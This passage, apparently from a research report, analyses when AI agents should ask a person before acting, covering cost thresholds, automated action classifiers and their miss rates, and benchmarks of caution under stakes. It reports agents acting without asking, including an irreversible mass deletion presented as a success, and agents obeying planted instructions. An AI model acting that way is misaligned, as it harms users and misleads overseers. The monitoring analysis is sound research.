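The last column assumes that the agent takes the cheaper option. If the agent still has a period of work to do, such as calculating each supplier's delivered price, it should ask the manager first. The answer arrives while the agent works if the manager is available, and otherwise the agent searches.

Wang and colleagues found that this effect is common when agents can search repeatedly. One more unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

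The result in the second row also depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Letting it keep searching after it asks lowers the cost to 3.55 but raises the chance that the manager has to answer, from 50% to 75%. Here the better design leads to more questions, so a company that chose the design with the lower ask rate would choose the worse one.

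### Several agents sharing one person

When several agents share one person, each answer makes the other agents wait. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The chance that a search finds the missing answer is 75% for task A, 10% for B and zero for C. The person is always available but can answer only one question per period.

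| Waiting tasks | Total cost if A is first | If B is first | If C is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only two tasks, the person should answer A first, because delaying it does the most harm. When C is added, the person should answer B before A, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. If A went first, B and C would probably both still need the person afterwards. A score calculated from each task separately can't always be right, because it would rank A and B the same way in both rows.

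Wang and colleagues' solution is to give each pair of tasks a penalty equal to the extra loss they incur by sharing a person instead of having one each. Suppose two agents are stuck until the person answers, their delays cause losses of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods, so the penalty is 2. The policy adds up these penalties when it decides which agents should search and which should ask.

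They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. It saved 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% compared with searching once and then asking. Most of that gain came from each agent deciding well for itself, since a policy that planned each task optimally but ignored the others cost only 1.1% more. Taking the other tasks into account mattered more in larger groups, where the saving over that policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

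In a case study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the purchasing tasks, with a scripted human and misleading documents mixed into the records. Coordination made no difference when the person was always available and searching had a high cost, because every agent asked. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks. The policy that ignored the other tasks asked all 4 questions and never searched, because a search that cost 1.5 and succeeded 24% of the time wasn't worthwhile for one agent alone. The pairwise policy saved 11% on average, compared with a predicted saving of about 9%, but the result varied a lot across only ten groups.

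The agents judged all 367 sets of search results correctly, which matched the model's assumption that every answer and every successful search is right. Agents in the model also never act on a guess, so the model doesn't include the stakes. Real records can be out of date. If a search returns an old delivery limit, it looks successful, and the agent proceeds without knowing that it may be wrong.

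### Waiting for more evidence

Evidence can also arrive as the agent works. Shaikh models a system in which a junior language model can hand a problem to a senior one at any point while writing its answer. Each token, or fragment of text, gives some indication of whether the finished answer will be right. For example, the junior model may have given several possible next tokens similar probabilities, which can suggest that the answer is less likely to be right.

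At the last token, the junior can't wait for more tokens, so it should hand over if its confidence is below q − γ/L, the threshold introduced earlier. Shaikh's simulation uses a senior that is right 90% of the time, a handover penalty of 0.15 and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer. These values give a final confidence threshold of 0.75, or an asking threshold of 0.25.

Before the last token, the junior can also continue and decide later. It should hand over only if

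γ + (1 − q)L ≤ κ + (average cost of deciding at the next step),

where κ is the cost of one more token. The left side is 0.25 in the simulation. Suppose the junior is 60% confident, so finishing the answer without further thought would lose 0.40. One more token costs 0.002 and will move its confidence to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. It will then finish at an expected loss of 0.10 or hand over at 0.25. Waiting costs 0.177 on average, which is 0.073 less than handing over now.

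The junior's average confidence is still 60% after the new token. Waiting helps because the token can change the decision, just as a usage report could change the decision to delete old exports. If the token could only move the junior's confidence to 70% or 50%, the junior would hand over either way, and waiting would waste 0.002.

In the simulation with 40-token answers, the best confidence threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, when it jumps to 0.75. The junior should therefore hand over before the last token only if it is almost certain to fail.

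| Rule | Problems handed over | Answers right | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare handing over now with finishing | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Allow for evidence still to come | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The first rule handed over 62% of problems at the first token, when little evidence was available. But waiting for more evidence is only right when tokens cost little. If each token cost ten times as much, the best policy would be to hand over immediately.

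Shaikh also tested handovers on 257 programming problems with two Qwen coding models. The junior solved 62.3% alone and the senior 80.9%. When the junior handed over as soon as its confidence fell below 50%, it passed on 37% of problems, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair solved 74.7% while generating slightly fewer tokens than the junior would have alone. Letting the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over gave about the same accuracy as handing over early, but took 41% more tokens than the junior alone. These comparisons count the senior's tokens the same as the junior's, although the senior is a much larger model, so they understate the computation both arrangements use.

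The test used one fixed threshold, so it shows that stopping early can save work but doesn't test the full stopping rule. It also shows that a second model helps less when it shares the first model's errors. The senior model failed 19% of all problems but 44% of those the junior model had failed, which implies an error correlation of about 0.5.

A handover ends the junior's work, but an agent can keep working after it asks a person a question. Because people take much longer to reply than models do, an agent that expects to need a person may do better to ask early and work while it waits, as in the purchasing example.

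### An automated reviewer

An approval gate can be automated. In Claude Code, a language model classifier takes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions as input and determines whether to block each action. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 12, 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in the mode that uses this check.

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Its catch rate d is therefore about 0.83 and its false rejection rate f is 0.004, although with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The table shows the gate formula's results for these figures, assuming a 5% chance of error, B = 10, L = 100 and an automated check that costs a hundredth as much as a question.

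| Reviewer | Catch rate (d) | False rejection rate (f) | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.5 |
| Paid testers | 0.136 | 0.03 | 3.9 |
| Good human reviewer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 7.0 |
| Perfect human reviewer | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Automated classifier | 0.83 | 0.004 | 8.6 |

At these stakes, using the classifier is better than asking even a perfect human, because the burden of asking outweighs the loss from the classifier's remaining errors. Asking the perfect human becomes the better choice when L is above about 112.

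A person can also review the actions that the classifier approves. By Bayes' rule, approval lowers the chance of error from 5% to 0.9%, so the reviewer has far fewer errors to catch. If the good reviewer still catches 80% of them, the range of stakes in which asking is best moves from 37–803 to about 210–4,730. The agent therefore no longer needs to ask at moderate stakes such as L = 100. At high stakes such as L = 1,000, where the agent should have refrained without the classifier, approved actions are safe enough to be worth asking about.

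However, the reviewer may not catch 80% of what is left. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 planted commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. With B = 10, such a low catch rate again rules out asking at any stakes.

### Where a human question still adds something

Asking a human helps more if the agent chooses which approved actions to ask about. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier is a quick filter that flags suspicious actions, including 8.5% of ordinary ones, and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage clears most of the false alarms, but also clears some dangerous actions.

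If the overall chance of error is 5%, an action that the filter flags and the second stage clears has a 6.3% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.4% for one that passes the filter. If the good reviewer stayed as accurate on these actions, asking about those flagged and then cleared would be worthwhile when L is above 29, and asking about those that pass the filter only when L is above 495. About 8% of all actions are flagged and then cleared, so asking about just these could still mean a lot of questions.

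Whether the agent should ask about a blocked action depends on how often its proposals are wrong. If 5% of all proposals are wrong, 92% of the blocked ones are wrong, and the agent should usually look for another way to do the task. If only 0.1% of all proposals are wrong, 83% of blocks are false alarms. In that case, at L = 100, asking the good reviewer about a blocked action is worth 3.4, while giving up is worth 0.

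Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both try another route before asking a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar automated reviewer for Codex. In their illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would once have required a person's approval. The reviewer denies 7 of these, and the agent finds a safer way in 4 cases and asks the user in 3. In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers could sometimes mislead it and that it isn't designed to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

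Checking whether the user has given permission is harder to automate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Because only the user can give permission, asking them specifically what they meant could be useful even where a general safety review isn't.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the classifier on requests that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed. It blocked the other 30% or so, but it also blocked 31.9% of the authorized actions, so a block is almost no evidence of whether an action is allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload. An agent with an unclear request should therefore not treat the classifier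 as a substitute for asking what the user wants.

Other mistakes can't be seen in the proposed command. A routine command can run a script that deletes source files, and the classifier may never see the script's contents. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then reads a summary of the effects and restores the earlier state if it blocks the command. They tested it on 102 tasks with hidden harm and 102 matching tasks in which the same command was safe.

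| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe tasks with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects a model predicts | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects observed in the copy | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented the most harm but did not reduce false alarms. With B = 10, L = 100 and a 5% chance of error, blocking 61.8% of right actions would lose an average of 5.9 per action, more than the 5 lost to errors without review.

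Wu and colleagues also compared the two approaches inside Claude Code, using the same agent and reviewing model. With Claude Code's own check, 62.7% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when the effects were observed first. On a broader set of coding tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The reviewing model came from OpenAI, so the comparison tests the design of Anthropic's check more than the classifier Anthropic deploys.

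Running the command first in an isolated copy works only if all its effects stay inside it, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access. The reviewer can see an attempted payment or software release but can't test the result, so it has to rely on a prediction or ask someone who knows what should happen.

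## Do AI agents ask more when more is at stake?

Under the basic rule, an agent should ask about smaller doubts when a mistake would do more harm. Most language models become more cautious at higher stakes when they judge an action described to them. They respond much less to stakes stated as numbers, and there is little evidence that higher stakes make them more cautious when they carry out the task themselves.

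### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test is DelegationBench, the source of the earlier figures on irreversibility. Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model decides whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, 12 for each of four features: the stakes, whether the action can be undone, whether the user requested it, and whether other people will see the result. The two versions of a pair differ only in the feature being tested. Ten models each judged every scenario five times, for a total of 7,800 judgments.

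Higher stakes lowered the rate of acting by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. The last column shows the largest change when Pochampally asked the same questions in a different format.

| Model | Fall with higher stakes | Fall when irreversible | Largest change with format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 47.5 |
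| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.3 | 16.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 26.7 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 63.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 20.0 | 23.8 |

When higher stakes changed how often a model acted without asking, the model almost always acted less often. Across the 120 combinations of ten models and 12 stakes pairs, the rate of acting fell in 76, stayed the same in 43 and rose in one. Irreversibility lowered the rate in 65 combinations and never raised it. An unchanged rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because asking (or acting) may be right in both versions of a pair.

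Whether the user had requested the action mattered more than either, with falls of 78 to 100 points. Whether other people would see the result hardly mattered, though it may matter to users. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who used an AI agent didn't want more confirmation just because a task had high stakes. They seemed to want it when an action was irreversible or visible to others, but the tasks differed in too many ways to tell which of the two mattered.

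A model that acts less doesn't always ask more. Across all scenarios, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose not to act, it asked for permission 77% of the time and refused 5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B asked 38% of the time and refused 27% of the time. Some refusals may be correct, since at very high stakes an agent can do better by leaving the task alone than by asking.

### Is it really the stakes?

Of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. If the high-stakes version also had a higher chance of error, even an agent that ignored the stakes would act less often, because a higher chance of error is a reason to ask at any level of stakes.

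When Pochampally removed those pairs, the average response to stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose from 46.7 to 76 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are possible only if five of the 12 stakes pairs remained, which means the seven removed pairs averaged about 63 points for Sol, 26 for Sonnet and 40 for Opus. So Sol seems to have reacted mostly to the other changes, and the two Claude models mostly to the stakes. But with five pairs, one pair can move the average by 20 points, and all 12 came from three kinds of situation.

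In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 600 people and 21 language models play a manager who assigns projects to either a human or an AI worker. For each project, the manager saw how accurate each worker would be, how much the human would enjoy the work, and a label of low, medium or high stakes. Giving the accuracy as a number separated the stakes from the chance of success.

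The researchers then estimated how many points of enjoyment it took to outweigh one point of accuracy. For people, it took 3.0 points at low stakes, 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high. If stakes multiply the value of accuracy but don't change the value of enjoyment, this number should rise in proportion to the stakes. People therefore behaved as if a high-stakes project mattered about twice as much as a low-stakes one.

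All 21 models also gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and 20 of them increased it by more than people did. The median increase from low to high stakes was 18.1 for the models and 3.2 for people. A model that started at the human rate of about 3 would therefore give accuracy about seven times as much weight at high stakes. Three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes. Nine of the ten models with available data used less reasoning at high stakes than at low, perhaps because the choice had become obvious.

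A change in the chance of success can't explain these results. But the results are about who should do a job, not whether to interrupt someone with a question. And because "high stakes" has no stated size, we can't tell whether a twofold or a sevenfold response is closer to correct.

### How much depends on the wording?

Pochampally's formats included the four options in a different order, a version written like a policy and an open-ended question. Both versions of a matched pair used the same format, so format can't explain the response to stakes. But format does make a model's overall rate of acting hard to interpret. Changing the format affected GPT-OSS-20B about as much as raising the stakes did, while it had almost no effect on Opus 4.8.

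A more serious worry is that models may react to the wording rather than to the stakes, because high-stakes scenarios usually sound more alarming. Pochampally tested this with six sets of scenarios that varied the words and the consequences separately. In one set, for example, the action was either "permanently delete" or "remove", and its target was either a disposable cache file or a student's thesis. In every set, the consequences mattered at least as much as the words. Averaged over the ten models, risky-sounding words changed how often they acted by 1 to 10 percentage points, depending on the set, and real consequences changed it by 1 to 94.

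*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found a much larger effect of wording in agents that worked with documents under a litigation hold, which is a legal duty to preserve them. Some agents saw the hold as an explicit warning and others as a plain fact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back every time after the warning and never after the plain fact. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time after the warning and 48% after the plain fact, and Gemini 3 Flash 43% and 14%. However, there were only seven cases, and chance could explain the gaps for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The effect also didn't appear consistently in a second setting, where agents published material. Still, a test that raises the stakes by adding a warning may mostly measure the response to the warning.

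### Why agreement with people hid the problem

Developers often evaluate an agent's caution by comparing its decisions with human labels. Three computer science students labeled Pochampally's scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the only model whose decisions never changed with the stakes, matched their majority label most often, 73.4% of the time.

This can happen because a majority of the students favored acting in only 10% of the low-stakes versions and none of the high-stakes ones. A model that never acted in these scenarios would almost always agree with the majority, yet it would not respond to stakes at all. The stakes pairs also make up only 24 of the 156 scenarios, so they have little influence on the overall score.

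To show that agreement with the students proves little, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It asks for information if it finds one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if it finds one of 14 risk words outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models responded as intended in 22 to 34.

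The labels can't show how strongly a model should respond to stakes, either. In only one of the ten stakes pairs that had a majority label for both versions did most students want the agent to act at low stakes but not at high stakes. The students rarely wanted the agent to act even at low stakes, so higher stakes could hardly make them more cautious.

### Judging an action and taking it

In all of Pochampally's results so far, the models judged an action someone else had proposed. In a follow-up, the same ten models carried out 48 of the scenarios as tasks. They had 15 simulated tools and could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40% to 6.7%. The drop was smaller for Claude Opus 4.8 (23.3%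 to 16.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (19.2% to 15.8%).

Several differences between the settings could be responsible. A model that judges a proposed deletion is shown the deletion and a list of options that includes asking for permission. A model with tools has to come up with the action itself, and its instructions don't mention permission, so it may never treat the deletion as a separate decision. Pochampally tried to isolate two of these differences in 48 new cases by varying whether the model saw the proposed action and how it was offered the option to ask. Neither had a clear effect, but the correct decision in those cases followed from a written rule, and the models got nearly all of them right.

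Each model more often took the actions it had more often judged acceptable. So some of the response to stakes may carry over from judgments to actions, but the overall level of caution does not.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found no sign that agents were more careful when more was at stake. The study planted instructions from people other than the user in the agents' tasks. Across 16 models, agents followed these instructions in 46% of runs when the action was reversible and stayed with the user, and in 45% when it moved money or sent out credentials. The two sets of instructions weren't matched, so the more dangerous ones might have been more convincing.

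*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking for confirmation, then presented it as a success. In another case, an agent tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33. A prudent agent would have questioned both requests, but a few cases can't show whether agents are more careful with large sums than with small ones.

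### When the costs are numbers

None of these tests gives L a value, so they can show the direction of a response but not whether its size is right. Pathak and Krishna's robot study, introduced earlier, does allow this. If p is the chance that the robot has correctly diagnosed its own failure, and repairs cost 1 when right and 11 when wrong, acting costs

p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p.

If the robot pays C to ask the simulated human, who is right 80% of the time, wrong 5% and otherwise no help, the expected cost is

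C + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05(11) = C + 3 − 1.5p.

The two are equal when p = (8 − C)/8.5. This gives the confidence levels quoted earlier: 0.82 when the penalty for asking, C, is 1, 0.59 when it is 3, and 0.24 when it is 6. At 10 the result is negative, so the agent never asks. Because the decision depends on the penalty for asking relative to the penalty for a mistake, raising the penalty for asking has the same effect as lowering the stakes.

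Pathak and Krishna stated these costs in the prompts of six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Without help, the models correctly diagnosed a failed grasp about 32% of the time. At that accuracy, asking and acting do equally well when a question costs about 5.3, so the models should have asked when it cost 1 or 3 and acted when it cost 6 or 10.

None of the models asked more when more was at stake. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every cost level. InternVL3's ask rate drifted down from 97% to 77%, and Llama 3.2's stayed between 19% and 29%. Cosmos-Reason2's ask rate changed with the wording of the prompt but not with the cost. It asked in 89% of cases when the prompt stated only the costs. When the prompt also told it to ask whenever its confidence was below the threshold, it asked in only 11%, because it always reported 100% confidence.

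Constant asking was nearly right when questions cost little, but it wasted about 5 units per failure when a question cost 10. Llama's infrequent asking did the most harm when questions cost little, wasting up to 5 units when a question cost 1. These models are small, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Researchers have tested larger models with exam questions, where the model can abstain instead of asking someone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose λ points and abstaining would score zero. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. This is the basic rule with c = 1, L = 1 + λ and a human who is never wrong, so the model should abstain when its chance of error is above

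1/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 when the penalty λ is 1, 0.09 when it is 10 and 0.01 when it is 100. Yet the models kept answering almost everything, even on very hard questions with a penalty of 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Their stated confidence did contain useful information. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano scored −0.69 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. If it had followed its stated confidence, it would have scored −0.004. Gemini 3 Flash would have improved from −0.52 to −0.17. Both improved scores are still below the zero a model would get by never answering, so the models were also overconfident.

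People don't necessarily become more cautious when more is at stake, either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), offering participants money for accuracy didn't make them significantly more willing to withhold an answer.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually refuse a losing bet when it is offered alone, but often accept it when it is attached to a question. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could never gain by answering. Models from 2024 still refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. When the researchers offered the same bet without a question to answer, the models refused it 93% to 99% of the time.

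The trouble seems to come from solving the problem, estimating the chance of being right and weighing the bet all at once. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a separate prompt for each step, its average score rose from −3.2 to −0.05 on questions where a mistake lost 8 points. Listing the same steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help. An agent in the middle of a task has even more to keep track of, which may be another reason models ask less when they act than when they judge.

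Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that the effect of a prompt's wording can easily be mistaken for a response to stakes. Moon prompted small open models to answer only if their chance of being right was above a stated level. Raising that level from 50% to 90%, which lowers the equivalent asking threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, should make a model abstain more.

| Change to the prompt | Average abstention rate |
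|---|---|
| Add a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | rose from 20% to 91% |
| Raise the required confidence from 50% to 90%, with that line | fell by 0.8 points |
| Raise the required confidence from 50% to 90%, without it | fell by 5.5 points |

With the line added, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lower level, so their rates had little room to rise. But four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, had more room and still raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. Someone who introduced the penalty and the "I abstain" option together would see a large rise in caution and might wrongly attribute it to the penalty.

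Larger models respond more to the required confidence. Moon cites an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the required confidence rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), large models also abstained more as the requirement rose, but according to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence. The questions had four options, so even a random guess would have been right 25% of the time. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%.

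A model's behavior at one level of stakes may also be a poor predictor of its behavior at another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' attitudes to risk were inconsistent across hypothetical financial bets of different sizes. A trial in which an agent manages $1,000 sensibly may therefore be weak evidence of how it would manage someone's retirement savings.

Penalties have a much larger effect in training than in a prompt, but a trained model can end up just as far from the threshold rule. *Act or Escalate?* also trains on cost ratios. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model that solved about 70% of a set of math problems lost points during training for wrong answers. It abstained on 1% to 3% of problems when the penalty was about 0.6 or 1.9. When the penalty was about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including problems it had always solved before, which a model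 following the rule would have kept answering.

### Turning stakes into rules

Developers can write down which actions an agent must ask about instead of relying on the model's sense of stakes. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies, such as one that allowed an agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. The models made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time. In a separate experiment with five model families, agents acted without required approval in only 2 of 600 trials. So the low ask rates in the tool tasks don't mean models are unable to stop and ask.

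A written rule covers only the actions its writer anticipated. For other actions, the software around the model can compare an estimate of the model's confidence with a threshold. When Moon did this, the models answered fewer questions as the required confidence rose, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the estimates had to be adjusted on the same kind of question. When they were adjusted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the models did worse at the 75% threshold than if they had never answered. A developer would therefore need to check the estimates against the agent's record on its own kind of work, and repeat the check when that work changes.

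## Do AI agents allow for their own accuracy and for the human's?

Besides the stakes, the basic rule requires an agent to estimate its own chance of error, e, and the human's, h. Language models ask less often when they are more likely to be right, but they differ widely in how sure they need to be before acting. Little research has tested whether they also ask an unreliable person less often.

### How sure does a model have to be?

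DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind. For example, the model might read that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then saw it again in a second turn and chose to act on it or escalate to a human.

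The researchers used the signal to control how accurate a model had reason to think it was. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different accuracies and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%, which is the model's implicit threshold. A higher implicit threshold means the model escalates more, although one sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this. Subtracting the implicit threshold from 1 gives the asking threshold, e*.

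The prompt in this part of the study didn't include values for c or L, so no threshold was wrong. But if the human is always right, e* equals c/L, so each threshold implies how many questions would be as bad as one mistake.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Asking threshold (e*) | Implied stakes, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
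| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 0.09 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | below 0 | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | below 0 | none |

All eight models escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose, but for the last two, the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, which no level of stakes would justify. Size doesn't predict the threshold either. The larger Qwen model needed 25 points more confidence than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini needed 38 points less than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would get an agent that treats mistakes as about a fifth as serious.

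These thresholds are approximate. Several models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, which a straight line can't show. Also, the accuracy in the signal is the statistical rule's, and a model that disagrees with the rule may be more or less accurate than the rule.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides more direct evidence that confidence affects such decisions. The researchers compared the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B on questions where it was confident with its activity where it wasn't. Gemma left fewer questions unanswered when they added the difference to its activity on other questions to boost its confidence, and more when they subtracted it to suppress confidence. Gemma had no one to ask, so the experiment shows only that confidence influences whether a model answers.

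### When the threshold and the self-estimate are both off

An agent that gets no signal about its accuracy has to judge it for itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated this judgment by removing the signal, measuring how often each model escalated, and finding the signaled accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

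If a model overestimates its accuracy, the actual accuracy below which it asks for help falls by the size of the overestimate. This can correct a bad threshold or make it worse. If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the model should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. Mistral Small's threshold is too cautious at 85%, but if it overestimated its accuracy by 10 points, it would escalate below 75%, as it should. The same overestimate would make Qwen3.5-9B escalate only below 46%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is right 50% of the time, so the model would almost never ask. In some conditions, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its accuracy by as much as 41 points.

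Improving a model's calibration can therefore make its decisions worse. If Mistral Small were not overconfident, it would ask about cases where it is 80% likely to be right, even though acting on them loses 0.8 on average and asking loses 1. A developer who corrects a model's confidence also needs to check its threshold, because neither predicts the other. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, estimated its own accuracy at 97% but escalated more than almost any other model.

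### Can prompts or training fix the threshold?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
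| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Choosing at random would be correct half the time. Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it also reasoned, while GPT-5-mini improved with either stated costs or reasoning. The scores don't measure how much the remaining errors would lose the user, because they treat acting at 74% accuracy and acting at 50% as equal mistakes, although acting at 74% loses far less.

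Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that worked through the expected losses. For example, if the signal gives an accuracy of 80% and a mistake is four times as bad as a question, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Asking has a loss of 1, so the model should act. After training on three of the four kinds of decision, Qwen chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases. It scored 100% on the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

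Without the signal, its score fell to about 84%. The model still applied the rule and did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a question, the model should ask unless it is at least 98% sure, so a made-up 80% usually leads to the right choice. When a mistake is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

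The rule it learned also assumes that the human is always right. This is reasonable for film ratings, because viewers know what they like, but a hotel employee can't be certain whether a guest will cancel. If the employee were wrong 15% of the time, the asking threshold at a ratio of 4 would be 0.25 + 0.15, or 0.40. A model that was 65% accurate, and so wrong 35% of the time, should then act, although the study would count that as a mistake. GPT-5-mini's original threshold of 0.47 looks much too high if the human is perfect, but it would be correct if the human were wrong 22% of the time.

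### An AI reviewer that knows the error rate

An AI that checks someone else's work must similarly choose between accepting the work and paying to verify it. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer described earlier checked short financial briefs, and a full check was better than none only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

The reviewer mostly followed this rule. When told that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where a full check is only slightly better than none, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every figure in every review. It almost always checked either everything or nothing.

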